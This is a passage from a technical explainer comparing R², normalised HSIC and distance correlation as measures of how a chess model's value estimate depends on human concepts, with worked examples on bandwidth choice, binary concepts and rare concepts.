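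Normalised HSIC approaches R² as both bandwidths grow. Larsen and Alexanderian study the approximation exp(−d²/2s²) ≈ 1 − d²/2s², which is accurate when the distance d is small compared with s. Centring this approximation leaves (vᵢ − v̄)(vⱼ − v̄)/s², the linear kernel divided by s². Raw HSIC therefore shrinks towards 0 even for a perfect linear relation, while in the normalised version the factors of s² cancel and R² remains. For "decisive position", R² is 0, so normalised HSIC approaches 0 as the bandwidths grow. The true score never reaches 0, because a Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, but with real data it would soon be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

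As both bandwidths shrink, each value becomes similar only to itself. V's three values allow two independent comparisons, won against lost and drawn against decisive, and the kernel's weights for them become equal. C distinguishes only drawn from decisive, so the score approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71. At s = 1, the weights are 0.865 for won against lost and 0.236 for drawn against decisive, and the score is 0.236/√(0.865² + 0.236²) ≈ 0.264. C's bandwidth doesn't affect the normalised score here, because a variable with two values allows only one comparison.

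Very small bandwidths are harmless in this example only because V and C take few values. If both are continuous, no two positions in a sample share a value, so K and L both become the identity matrix. The centred matrices are then equal, and the estimated normalised HSIC is 1 even if V and C are independent. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, note that the kernel matrix loses all relevant information about the data when the bandwidth is either extremely small or extremely large.

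### The median heuristic and its critics

The usual way to avoid both extremes is the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth from the median distance between pairs of data points. It needs no tuning and adapts to the units of the data, since doubling every value also doubles the bandwidth. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* reports that it performs quite well in many applications. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) defends it as a reasonable default for the related problem of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. That paper's theory applies when the squared bandwidth is well above the total variance of the data. The heuristic gives a squared bandwidth of roughly twice that variance, which is at the edge of what the theory covers.

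The median heuristic has several versions, though. Larsen and Alexanderian set s to the median distance, which is 1 for the three values of V in the small example. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* instead sets 2s² to the median squared distance, which makes s about 0.71. The smaller s raises normalised HSIC from 0.264 to 0.465, so naming the median heuristic isn't enough to specify a score.

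Garreau and colleagues found very little theory behind the median heuristic, despite its popularity, and could not trace its origin. They proved that the median converges to a fixed value as the sample grows, which makes the bandwidth reproducible but not necessarily suitable for the relation being measured. They also showed that when the data form two well-separated groups, the distances within the groups largely determine the median, because at least half of all pairs come from the same group.

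Concept presence is an extreme case of this, because every distance within a group is 0. If we draw a large sample from the small example, 5/9 of the pairs have the same C, so the median distance is 0 and the Gaussian kernel would divide by 0. A simple alternative is a kernel that returns 1 if two values are equal and 0 otherwise, which *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* uses for discrete data.

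Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Kernel Choice for Score Function-based Causal Discovery*, object that the heuristic ignores how the variables are related. They simulated a chain in which Z influences Y and Y influences X, both through rapidly oscillating cosine functions. A causal discovery method with a bandwidth of twice the median distance missed the link between Y and X, and wrongly indicated that Z also influences X directly. The method used kernel regression rather than an HSIC score, but the smoothing that caused the failure would affect HSIC in much the same way. Wang and colleagues instead fit the bandwidth to the data. This needs care, because simply letting the existing method train its own bandwidth led to a trivial solution in which all the data points looked alike.

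The heuristic can also fail when there are many variables. Larsen and Alexanderian tested it on the model Y = X₁ + X₂/2 + X₃/3 + …, where each input matters less than the one before. With 5 or 15 inputs, rankings based on HSIC agreed with the Sobol indices. With 50 inputs and 5,000 samples, one HSIC index suggested that no input mattered, and another that all of them mattered equally. To compare all inputs with Y at once, the method multiplies 50 kernels, and under the resulting kernel each sample is similar to almost nothing but itself. They address this by letting the squared bandwidth grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A score for a single concept and V doesn't have this problem, but a joint score for dozens of concepts could.

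### Comparing HSIC scores

Raw HSIC has no fixed upper limit, and its size depends on choices unrelated to the strength of the dependence. With linear kernels, measuring material in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns multiplies HSIC by 10,000. With Gaussian kernels of a fixed bandwidth, rescaling V from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] lowers HSIC in the small example from 0.0138 to 0.0015.

The upper bound on raw HSIC also differs between concepts. For a given V, it is proportional to the square root of HSIC(C, C). With s = 1, this square root is 0.175 for "decisive position" and 0.037 for a concept present in only 5% of positions, like those that Schut and colleagues derived from Stockfish's terms. The rare concept could therefore have a much lower raw HSIC even if it were as closely related to V as its frequency allows.

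Normalising removes the effect of this ceiling but not the effect of the bandwidth. In the rescaling example, normalised HSIC also falls, from 0.264 to 0.065, unless the bandwidth for V shrinks with V's range. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the kernels, bandwidth rule and estimator match and the positions come from similar distributions.

Even with identical settings, a ranking of concepts by normalised HSIC partly reflects the shapes of their relations to V. V completely determines both "won position" and "decisive position", but at s = 1 the first scores 0.79 and the second 0.26. At s = 0.25 their scores are equal.

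## How does distance correlation work, and how is it related to HSIC?

The choice of bandwidth can change an HSIC score by a large factor, and there is no agreed way to choose it. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance correlation, which has no bandwidth and is computed directly from the distances between data points. Roughly, the score is high if pairs of positions that differ in the concept C also tend to differ in the value estimate V.

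### From pairwise distances to a score

Distance correlation is calculated from the distance between every two positions, measured once in V and once in C, which gives two n × n tables for n positions. In the small example, where C marks the decisive positions, a lost and a won position are 2 apart in V and 0 apart in C. A drawn position is 1 away from each of them in both variables.

Distances are never negative, so the average product of these raw distances would be positive even for independent variables. A position with an extreme V is also far from almost every other position. Double centring deals with both problems by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average, as HSIC does with similarities.

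Let A_kl be the centred distance in V between positions k and l. A positive A_kl means that the two positions are further apart than their average distances from all positions would suggest, and a negative one means that they are closer. The same steps turn the distances in C into B_kl. In the small example the centred distances are:

| | V: lost | V: drawn | V: won | C: lost | C: drawn | C: won |
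|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lost | −10/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 | −2/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 |
| drawn | 2/9 | −4/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | −8/9 | 4/9 |
| won | 8/9 | 2/9 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 4/9 | −2/9 |

The squared distance covariance, dCov², is the average of the products A_kl × B_kl. As with HSIC, only the two entries that pair a lost position with a won one lower the total. The nine products add up to 72/81, and dividing by 9 gives dCov² = 8/81.

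The last step is normalisation. The squared distance variance of a variable is its dCov² with itself, which is 40/81 for V and 16/81 for C. Then

dCor² = dCov²(V, C) / √(dCov²(V, V) × dCov²(C, C)) = (8/81) / √(40/81 × 16/81) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.316.

Distance correlation, dCor, is the square root of this, about 0.562. Both are true values, and R² is 0 for the same data.

### dCor or dCor²

Some papers and programs report dCor and others report dCor², often under the same name. Székely and colleagues define distance correlation as dCor, the square root of dCor². *The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) gives a range of −1 to 1 for its normalised scores. This suggests it uses the squared version, because some bias-corrected estimates of dCor² can be negative, while a square root can't.

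The difference between dCor and dCor² matters most for weak relations. A dCor of 0.1 is the same result as a dCor² of 0.01, but the first looks like a modest effect and the second like none. Running unfamiliar software on the three rows of the small example shows which one it reports. A program that doesn't correct for bias should return 0.316 for dCor² or 0.562 for dCor.

### Why a score of zero means independence

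Székely and colleagues define distance covariance through characteristic functions and derive the calculation with distances from that. The characteristic function of V is f_V(t) = E[exp(itV)], where i is the imaginary unit. It averages a wave of frequency t over the distribution of V, and its values at all frequencies determine that distribution completely. The joint characteristic function is f_{V,C}(t, u) = E[exp(itV + iuC)]. V and C are independent if and only if it equals f_V(t) × f_C(u) at every pair of frequencies. Distance covariance adds up the squared differences:

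dCov² = (1/π²) ∬ |f_{V,C}(t, u) − f_V(t) f_C(u)|² / (t² u²) dt du.

In the small example, the difference between the joint function and the product is

(2/9)(1 − cos t)(1 − exp(iu)),

and its squared size is (8/81)(1 − cos t)²(1 − cos u). The integrals of (1 − cos t)²/t² and (1 − cos u)/u² are both π, which cancels the π² in front and leaves 8/81, as before.

The squared difference is never negative and its weight is always positive, so the integral can be 0 only if the difference is 0 everywhere. This is central to a theorem by Székely and colleagues. If V and C have finite first moments, meaning that the averages of |V| and |C| are finite, dCor lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 exactly when the variables are independent. V always meets the condition because it stays between −1 and 1. A concept score would fail it only if extreme values were so common that its average size was infinite. According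 to *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010), such a measure had seemed beyond the scope of ordinary applied statistics, where Pearson's correlation was the standard tool.

The theorem concerns the true value of dCor, but the usual estimate from a sample is nearly always above 0, even for independent variables. Székely and colleagues therefore checked how often a test based on distance covariance detects dependence in samples of realistic size. In one simulation, they drew five normal variables and multiplied each by independent normal noise. The average of each product stays at 0 whatever the value of the original variable, and only the spread changes, as V's does in sharp positions. With up to 240 observations per sample, their test clearly outperformed the classical likelihood ratio test, and tests based on ranks and signs did not improve as samples grew. The distance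 test also came close to the likelihood ratio test for normal variables with correlations of 0.1, where the relation is linear and the likelihood ratio test is optimal.

A sample has a dCor of 1 only if its points lie on a straight line, so dCor can be below 1 even when one variable completely determines the other. In the small example, V determines C, but dCor is 0.562. If X is uniform on (−1, 1) and Y = X², then dCor² is 0.24 and dCor is 0.49. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) uses this parabola to show that a network's features can be redundant even when their correlation is 0. Distance correlation would detect the redundancy, but a score of 0.49 doesn't show that one feature can be computed exactly from the other.

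### Two normal variables

If two variables are jointly normal with correlation ρ, Székely and colleagues show that

dCor² = [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) − ρ arcsin(ρ/2) − √(4 − ρ²) + 1] / (1 + π/3 − √3).

The relation is linear in this case, so R² = ρ² describes it fully and makes a good yardstick.

| ρ | R² | dCor² | dCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.454 |
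| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.422 | 0.650 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.754 | 0.868 |

For normal variables, dCor is between 0.89 and 1 times the absolute value of the correlation, so it is better read on the scale of a correlation than as a share of variance. At a correlation of 0.5, dCor is 0.454, nearly double the 25% of the variance that a straight line accounts for. The dCor² of 0.206 is closer to 25%, but it isn't a share of variance either, because it is computed from distances rather than prediction errors. Reading dCor on the scale of a correlation works only when the joint distribution is roughly normal, as the parabola shows.

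### Distance covariance as a form of HSIC

The formula for dCov² can also be written with three averages over random positions:

dCov² = E[|V − V′| |C − C′|] + E|V − V′| × E|C − C′| − 2 E[|V − V′| |C − C″|].

This is the formula for HSIC with distances in place of similarities, as *Robust Independence Tests with Finite Sample Guarantees for Synchronous Stochastic Linear Systems* makes plain by giving both. A distance is not a kernel, however, because it is smallest for the most similar points. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, resolved the difficulty by building a kernel from the distance:

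k(v, v′) = ½ (|v − v₀| + |v′ − v₀| − |v − v′|),

where v₀ is any fixed reference point. With v₀ = 0, two values on opposite sides of 0 have a similarity of 0, and two on the same side have a similarity equal to whichever is closer to 0.

The first two terms each depend on only one of the points, so double centring removes them, and v₀ disappears as well. What remains is −½ times the centred distance. The same happens for C. When the two centred tables are multiplied, the minus signs cancel and the halves make a quarter, so

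dCov²(V, C) = 4 × HSIC(V, C).

The small example confirms this. The distance-induced kernel for V is 1 for two won positions or two lost positions, and 0 for all other pairs. The kernel for C is 1 for any two decisive positions and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then 2/9 + 8/81 − 8/27 = 2/81, which is a quarter of 8/81.

Normalising cancels the factor of 4, so dCor² exactly equals normalised HSIC with distance-induced kernels. dCor², rather than the unsquared dCor, is therefore the version to compare with normalised HSIC or R².

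Earlier attempts to link distance covariance to HSIC looked at the weights on the frequencies. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, or any other kernel that depends only on the difference between two points, can be written as the same integral over characteristic functions with a different weight. But the total weight is finite for these kernels and infinite for distance covariance, which uses 1/(t²u²), so none of them can reproduce it. The distance-induced kernel can because it also depends on where the points are. In the small example, it gives two wins a similarity of 1 and two draws a similarity of 0, even though the difference in V is zero within each pair.

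The equivalence also works in reverse. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that a kernel generates a distance, k(v, v) + k(v′, v′) − 2k(v, v′), provided it separates distinct points. For the Gaussian kernel this is

2 − 2 exp(−(v − v′)²/2s²),

which levels off at 2 once the points are a few bandwidths apart. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is thus a distance covariance in which all remote pairs count as about equally remote. Plain distance keeps growing.

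### The regression view

Edelmann and Goeman (2022) interpret both measures through regression in *A Regression Perspective on Generalized Distance Covariance and the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion*. One benefit is that the tests can then account for nuisance covariates, which are other variables whose influence the researcher wants to exclude.

HSIC is a sum of squared covariances between features of V and features of C. Each squared covariance is the R² of a regression of one feature on the other, multiplied by the variances of both. HSIC and distance covariance are therefore both weighted sums of R² values, but they use different features and weights. *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula* (2023) also starts from the link with HSIC, and breaks distance covariance into a sum based on correlations to make it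 easier to interpret.

For distance covariance between two single numbers, the features can be very simple. The distance between two values is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. The features can therefore be yes-or-no records of whether V exceeds a threshold t and whether C exceeds a threshold u, which gives

dCov² = 4 ∬ Cov(1[V > t], 1[C > u])² dt du,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

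In the small example, a threshold between −1 and 0 separates lost positions from the rest, and exceeding it has a covariance of −1/9 with C. A threshold between 0 and 1 separates won positions from the rest, and exceeding it has a covariance of +1/9 with C. Each range of thresholds has length 1, so the squared covariances add up to 2/81, and multiplying by 4 gives 8/81. The ordinary covariance of V and C is the same sum without the squares or the factor of 4, so the two terms cancel and it equals 0.

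The variance of 1[C > u] is q(1 − q), where q is the share of positions above the threshold. It is largest, at 0.25, when the threshold splits the data in half, and only about 0.01 when 1% of positions lie above it, so distance covariance gives most weight to contrasts between large groups of positions. Suppose C counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move. A chess player can claim a draw after fifty such moves by each side, so C might matter a great deal close to that limit and hardly at all before. Few positions are that close, so even a strong effect there would add little to the score.

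### What still differs in practice

Despite the equivalence, the two measures usually behave differently in practice, because most researchers use HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and distance correlation with plain distances. For example, rescaling V from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] halves its distances, which halves dCov² but leaves dCor² at 0.316. With a fixed bandwidth, normalised HSIC fell from 0.264 to 0.065 under the same change. Székely and colleagues chose the weight 1/(t²u²) partly to avoid this dependence on units. They show that with a weight whose integral is finite, shrinking both variables drives the normalised score towards ρ², so dependent variables with no correlation could score arbitrarily close to 0 because of their units. Distance correlation is unaffected only by linear changes of scale. Converting an engine's evaluation from pawns to a winning probability is nonlinear, so it changes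 the distance correlation.

Distance correlation is normalised by definition, whereas "HSIC" in a paper may mean the raw or the normalised score. But a few extreme concept scores can dominate the distances in distance correlation, while HSIC with a Gaussian kernel limits their influence.

Distance correlation has no bandwidth, but it still requires choosing an exponent. Székely and colleagues allow distances to be raised to a power between 0 and 2, and plain distance is the power 1. The table gives the resulting dCor² for "decisive position" and for "won position", the concept that is 1 only when V = 1.

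| Power of the distance | dCor², decisive | dCor², won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

At a power of 2, the score is R², and a score of zero no longer guarantees independence. Lower powers give more weight to fine differences, much as narrower bandwidths do. The default power of 1 in effect fixes a setting that HSIC leaves open. For this V, it gives any yes-or-no concept the same score as normalised HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.91 for V.

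With that setting, distance correlation is more sensitive to broad patterns than to fine ones. Sejdinovic and colleagues simulated two variables between −π and π whose joint density is proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy). Increasing the whole number ℓ makes the pattern finer but keeps its peaks and troughs equally pronounced. The true dCor² is about 0.13/ℓ⁴, so it falls from 0.13 to 0.008 when ℓ goes from 1 to 2.

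Even so, distance covariance detected this dependence better than HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic. Sejdinovic and colleagues explain that the median distance reflects the overall spread of the data, which was much wider than the pattern. The Gaussian kernel did better than plain distance on other data, made by rotating independent variables so that they became dependent but stayed uncorrelated. Distances raised to a power of 1/3 or less beat the Gaussian kernel on both datasets. They conclude that a power of 1 is a reasonable default, though it wasn't the most sensitive choice in either experiment. So a preference for broad patterns doesn't mean distance correlation will do worse than HSIC as people commonly run it. A Gaussian kernel has the advantage when someone knows the scale of the pattern and sets the bandwidth to match.

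Both measures also accept vectors, so a researcher could compare V with all 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero layer at once. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) shows that when both variables are vectors with very many components, the sample versions of distance covariance and HSIC come close to a multiple of the summed squared covariances between single components. Tests based on them can then detect only linear dependence. The paper proposes computing the measure for each pair of components and adding up the results. The problem doesn't arise when comparing a single concept score with V, because each has only one component.

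## What changes when a concept is only present or absent?

Many concepts that researchers study have only two values. Raman and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning agents choose actions from human concepts, describe binary concepts as standard. Such a concept divides the positions into those with it and those without it. C and V are independent exactly when V has the same distribution in both groups. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*, use this fact to turn tests of independence into tests of whether groups differ.

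Let p be the share of positions with the concept, V₁ the value estimate of a random position with the concept, and V₀ that of a random position without it. R², normalised HSIC and dCor² then have the same form. Each is p(1 − p) times a squared distance between the distributions of V₁ and V₀, divided by a measure of V's overall spread.

### R² and the two averages

For R², the distance is the difference between the two group averages, D = E[V₁] − E[V₀]. The average of CV is p × E[V₁], because C is 0 in all other positions, so

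Cov(C, V) = p E[V₁] − p × (p E[V₁] + (1 − p) E[V₀]) = p(1 − p)D.

The variance of C is p(1 − p), and therefore

R² = p(1 − p)D² / Var(V).

In the small example, the concept "won position" has p = 1/3 and group averages of 1 and −1/2, so D is 1.5 and R² is 2/9 × 2.25/(2/3) = 0.75. For "decisive position", both averages are 0, so R² is 0.

Any function g of a concept C that is either 0 or 1 can be written as the straight line g(0) + [g(1) − g(0)]C, so this R² is also the correlation ratio. A regression tree or a neural network can therefore do no better than the least-squares line, which already predicts the two group averages. If a flexible regression on one binary concept predicts held-out data better than the line does, the difference is due to chance or to how the two were fitted.

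With several binary concepts, a flexible regression can still gain from interactions. Suppose V is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and −1 otherwise, and each concept is present in half of the positions, independently of the other. V then has the same distribution whether or not either concept, taken alone, is present, so R², HSIC and distance correlation are all 0 for each concept. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) simulated a pattern of this kind, with two relevant features among 22, in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*. An HSIC method that scored each feature together with the others found the right two even in small samples, while Pearson correlation and mutual information, applied to one feature at a time, did not.

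Turning a graded concept into a binary one can also change what R² detects. In the earlier example, where Y = X² and X is uniform on (−1, 1), the linear R² is 0 and the correlation ratio is 1. If the concept counts as present when X > 0, Y has the same distribution in both groups, so Y is independent of the binary concept. If it counts as present only in the top 5%, where X > 0.9, the average of Y is 0.90 with the concept and 0.30 without it, which gives an R² of 0.19. Applying a cut-off is a nonlinear transformation of the score, so R² can detect a dependence on the binary concept even when it misses the dependence on the graded one.

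### HSIC and the maximum mean discrepancy

With the linear kernel cc′ for the concept, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between C and the features of V. The covariance of C with any feature of V follows from the calculation above, and equals p(1 − p) times the difference between that feature's two group averages. Squaring these covariances and adding them up gives

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × MMD²,

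where MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions of V₁ and V₀. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning*, define it as the largest difference between E[f(V₁)] and E[f(V₀)] for any function f in the kernel's family, with a limit on the norm of f. Without that limit, one could enlarge the difference at will by multiplying f by a constant. In terms of the kernel,

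MMD² = E[k(V₁, V₁′)] + E[k(V₀, V₀′)] − 2 E[k(V₁, V₀)],

where V₁′ and V₀′ come from second, independent positions in the same groups. MMD² is large when values of V resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. With a characteristic kernel, it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

For "decisive position" and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the three averages are 0.568, 1 and 0.607, so MMD² is 0.355 and HSIC is (2/9)² × 0.355 = 0.0175. The earlier value of 0.0138 used a Gaussian kernel for C as well. Any kernel l on a binary variable multiplies the result by l(0, 0) + l(1, 1) − 2l(0, 1), which is 0.787 for that Gaussian kernel. Panda and colleagues give the same relation for kernels that depend only on the difference between two values. In their theorem as printed, the kernel's part of the factor is k(0, 1) − k(0, 0), which is negative for a Gaussian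 kernel. The two terms have to be swapped for MMD to have its usual, non-negative meaning.

Normalising cancels the factor for C's kernel, and what remains is

normalised HSIC = p(1 − p) × MMD² / √HSIC(V, V).

With a linear kernel for V, MMD² is D² and the denominator is Var(V), which gives R² again.

Published formulas can look different because they compare different groups. Novello and colleagues write HSIC as p² times the squared MMD between the cases with a property and all cases. Their formula has no (1 − p)² factor because all cases include the ones with the property, which makes the distance 1 − p times the distance between cases with and without it. They also define their binary variable from the output, asking which settings distinguish the best 10% of trained neural networks from the rest. Someone studying a chess model could do the same by marking the positions where V exceeds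 0.9 and asking which graded concepts have a different distribution there.

Song and colleagues remove the frequency factor from raw HSIC by coding the label as 1/m₊ for the m₊ positive cases and −1/m₋ for the m₋ negative ones, which puts the two codes further apart when the label is rarer. HSIC is then close to the squared MMD times a constant that depends only on the sample size. They add that this connection fails for binary labels in general. With 0/1 labels, though, the only difference is the factor p²(1 − p)², which affects comparisons between concepts of different frequency but not between different outputs for the same concept.

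### Distance correlation and the energy distance

Distance correlation compares the groups through

E = 2 E|V₁ − V₀| − E|V₁ − V₁′| − E|V₀ − V₀′|.

The first term is twice the average gap between a position with the concept and one without it. The other two terms subtract the average gaps within each group. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Feature-Label Dependence Using Gini Distance Statistics*, call this quantity the energy distance. Other authors use that name for its square root, in which case E is the squared energy distance. E is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same.

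*Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) shows that the energy distance is a special case of MMD, just as distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. With the distance-induced kernel from the previous section, MMD² is E/2 and the factor for C is 1. Since dCov² is four times HSIC,

dCov²(V, C) = 2p²(1 − p)² × E.

The dCov² of C with itself is 4p²(1 − p)², whose square root is 2p(1 − p). Dividing by this and by the corresponding root for V gives

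dCor² = p(1 − p) × E / dVar(V).

Here dVar(V) is V's distance standard deviation, the square root of its dCov² with itself. For "decisive position", a decisive and a drawn position are always 1 apart in V, two decisive positions are 1 apart on average, and two drawn ones are 0 apart. So E = 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. With p(1 − p) = 2/9 and dVar(V) = √40/9, the formula gives 2/√40 = 1/√10, which matches the earlier result.

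E and D can both be read from the cumulative distributions of V in the two groups. Let F₁(t) be the share of positions with the concept in which V is at most t, and F₀(t) the same share without it. Then

D = ∫ (F₀(t) − F₁(t)) dt and E = 2 ∫ (F₀(t) − F₁(t))² dt.

For "decisive position", F₀ − F₁ is −1/2 between −1 and 0, and +1/2 between 0 and 1. These values cancel in D but not in E.

Zhang and colleagues prefer another measure for categories, the Gini distance correlation. It takes the average distance between two random positions, subtracts the average distance within groups (weighted by group size), and divides the difference by the overall average. For a binary concept this equals p(1 − p)E divided by E|V − V′|, so only the denominator differs from dCor². "Decisive position" scores 2/9 ÷ 8/9 = 0.25, which is easier to interpret than a dCor² of 0.316 because it means that average distances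 are 25% smaller within the groups than overall. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the corresponding covariance is less likely to miss a dependence than distance covariance when both use the same threshold. With only two groups, however, the two covariances differ only by a constant factor that depends on p, so the advantage comes from applying one threshold to two different scales.

### Differences in spread and shape

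The table lists the parts of each formula, with Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1 for HSIC. Each score is the group difference multiplied by p(1 − p) = 2/9 and divided by the spread of V.

| Measure | Group difference | Spread of V | Difference, decisive | Score, decisive | Difference, won | Score, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | D² | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Normalised HSIC | MMD² | 0.299 | 0.355 | 0.26 | 1.061 | 0.79 |
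| dCor² | E | 0.703 | 1 | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.79 |

A binary concept has only two values, so its relationship to the model's outputs has no curvature for HSIC or distance correlation to detect. These measures can add to R² only if outputs with and without the concept differ in more than their averages, for instance in the spread or shape of their distributions.

In chess, castling on opposite sides might change the spread of V without changing its mean. Both players can then advance pawns against the enemy king without exposing their own, which makes the game sharper without favouring either side. Suppose the kings are castled on opposite sides in 20% of positions, and V is spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8 in those positions and between −0.2 and 0.2 in the rest. Then D and R² are 0, while the energy distance E is 0.15, dVar(V) is 0.12 and dCor² is 0.20. A model with these estimates would treat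 opposite-side castling as a sign that one player is probably much better, but not as a sign of which one.

E also grows when one group's values are higher on average, so a high dCor² alone doesn't show that the groups differ in spread. Subtracting each group's average from its values of V and recomputing E can separate the two effects. For "won position" this lowers E from 2.5 to 0.5, so most of the distance came from the difference in averages. For "decisive position" E stays at 1, because both averages were already 0.

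### Rare concepts

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of the positions have the concept and 0.0099 when 1% do. Suppose the concept shifts the average of V by one standard deviation, as measured within each group, and leaves the spread unchanged. The total variance is then 1 + p(1 − p) times the variance within groups, so

R² = p(1 − p) / (1 + p(1 − p)).

| Frequency p | R² for a shift of one standard deviation | Highest possible R² if V is normal |
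|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.072 |

The concept's effect on each position where it is present is the same in every row of the second column. R² falls because a rare concept accounts for little of the variation across all positions. If V is normally distributed within each group, dCor² falls similarly, from about 0.19 at p = 0.5 to 0.008 at p = 0.01. Raw HSIC falls much faster, by a factor of more than 600, because it contains p²(1 − p)².

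The last column instead assumes that V is normally distributed overall and that the concept is present in exactly the positions with the highest V. This gives the highest R² possible for a concept of that frequency. At the 5% frequency that Schut and colleagues used for Stockfish's terms, the maximum is 0.22. An R² of 0.15 would be modest for a concept present half of the time, but it would be two thirds of the maximum for one present 5% of the time.

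Balancing the data raises the scores of rare concepts. If a concept normally occurs in 1% of positions and a researcher collects equal numbers of positions with and without it, the R² in the table rises from 0.0098 to 0.20. Balancing the small example raises the dCor² of "decisive position" from 0.316 to 1/√5, or 0.447, although E is still 1. Balanced data make it easier to compare the effects of concepts that differ in frequency, but R² then no longer measures the share of V's variance that the concept accounts for in ordinary games.

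It is therefore worth reporting D and p next to any score, along with the distribution of V in each group, for example as two histograms. The standard deviations within the groups, σ₁ and σ₀, let readers work out R² for any other frequency:

R² = p(1 − p)D² / (pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₀² + p(1 − p)D²).

### When adding a concept lowers HSIC

Researchers sometimes choose the set of concepts that has the highest joint HSIC with an output. In *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, Liu and Ruan (2024) prove that this can leave out a concept needed to predict the output, even with unlimited data and kernels that detect every dependence. Their counterexample uses only yes-or-no variables.

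Suppose a model rates half of the positions as won and half as lost. One concept is present in 90% of the won positions and 10% of the lost ones, another in 80% and 20%, and the two are independent within each group. If the concepts are coded as −1 and 1, and HSIC is computed with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 for the concepts and a linear kernel for the output, the first concept alone has an HSIC of 0.277, but both together have only 0.245. The second concept is still informative, because when the first is present, the probability that the model rates a position as won is 97% if the second is also present and 69% if it is absent.

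The joint score is lower because the second concept makes positions look less alike even when they match on the first. A regression on both concepts avoids this, since adding a concept can't lower the true R² of the best prediction.

### The zero-bandwidth trap

For "decisive position", the median heuristic gave a bandwidth of 0, which a Gaussian kernel can't use. The same happens with nearly every binary concept, because two independently drawn positions differ in C with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. Garreau and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the median to be above 0 in their definition.

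The exception is a nearly balanced sample. Garreau and colleagues count each pair of distinct points once, which excludes the zero distance from a point to itself. Slightly more than half of the pairs can then differ, and the median is 1 if the sizes of the two groups differ by less than √n. In a sample of 10,000 positions, this condition holds when the concept is present in 4,951 to 5,049 of them. If the true frequency is exactly 0.5, a random sample meets the condition only about two-thirds of the time, so the same code could run on one sample and fail on the next.

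This problem is easy to run into because the median heuristic is a common default. Panda and colleagues use it for HSIC in hyppo, their Python package of independence tests. If the median is zero, a program may return an error or an undefined value, add a tiny constant to the bandwidth, or take the median of the non-zero distances only. Adding a tiny constant in effect gives the equal-or-not kernel that *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* uses for discrete data. Taking the median of the non-zero distances gives a bandwidth of 1. Raw HSIC is about 2.5 times as large with the tiny constant as with a bandwidth of 1, but normalised HSIC is the same.

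Novello and colleagues put discrete and continuous variables on the same scale by replacing each discrete value with a random number from an interval whose length equals the value's frequency. A concept with p = 0.05 would become a random number between 0 and 0.95 when absent and between 0.95 and 1 when present. This also keeps the median distance well above 0, but the random numbers add noise unrelated to V. For a single binary concept, it is simpler to use the linear kernel cc′, which has no bandwidth, and keep the median heuristic for V.

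## What does it mean when the three measures disagree?

The three measures usually give different numbers for the same concept. Some differences come from the relation between the concept C and the value estimate V, and others from the measures themselves. The table lists the main patterns, with a check that helps to tell the causes apart. "HSIC" here means normalised HSIC, and distance correlation appears as dCor², the version comparable to R².

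| Pattern | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All high | V mostly rises or mostly falls with C | Plot V against C with a running average |
| All high | One variable's formula contains the other | Compare the two definitions |
| Low R², high dCor² or HSIC | The average of V rises and then falls | See whether a flexible regression beats the line on held-out data |
| Low R², high dCor² or HSIC | Only the spread of V changes | Regress the squared errors on C |
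| Low R², high dCor² or HSIC | A few extreme concept scores flatten the line | Recompute R² without them |
| High R², low HSIC | A few extreme positions create the line | Recompute R² without them |
| High R², low HSIC | The bandwidth is too narrow | Recompute HSIC at several bandwidths |
| HSIC well above dCor² | V changes over short distances in C | Average V in narrow bins of C |
| dCor² well above HSIC | The relation is broad and the bandwidth narrow | Recompute HSIC at several bandwidths |

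### Going through the patterns

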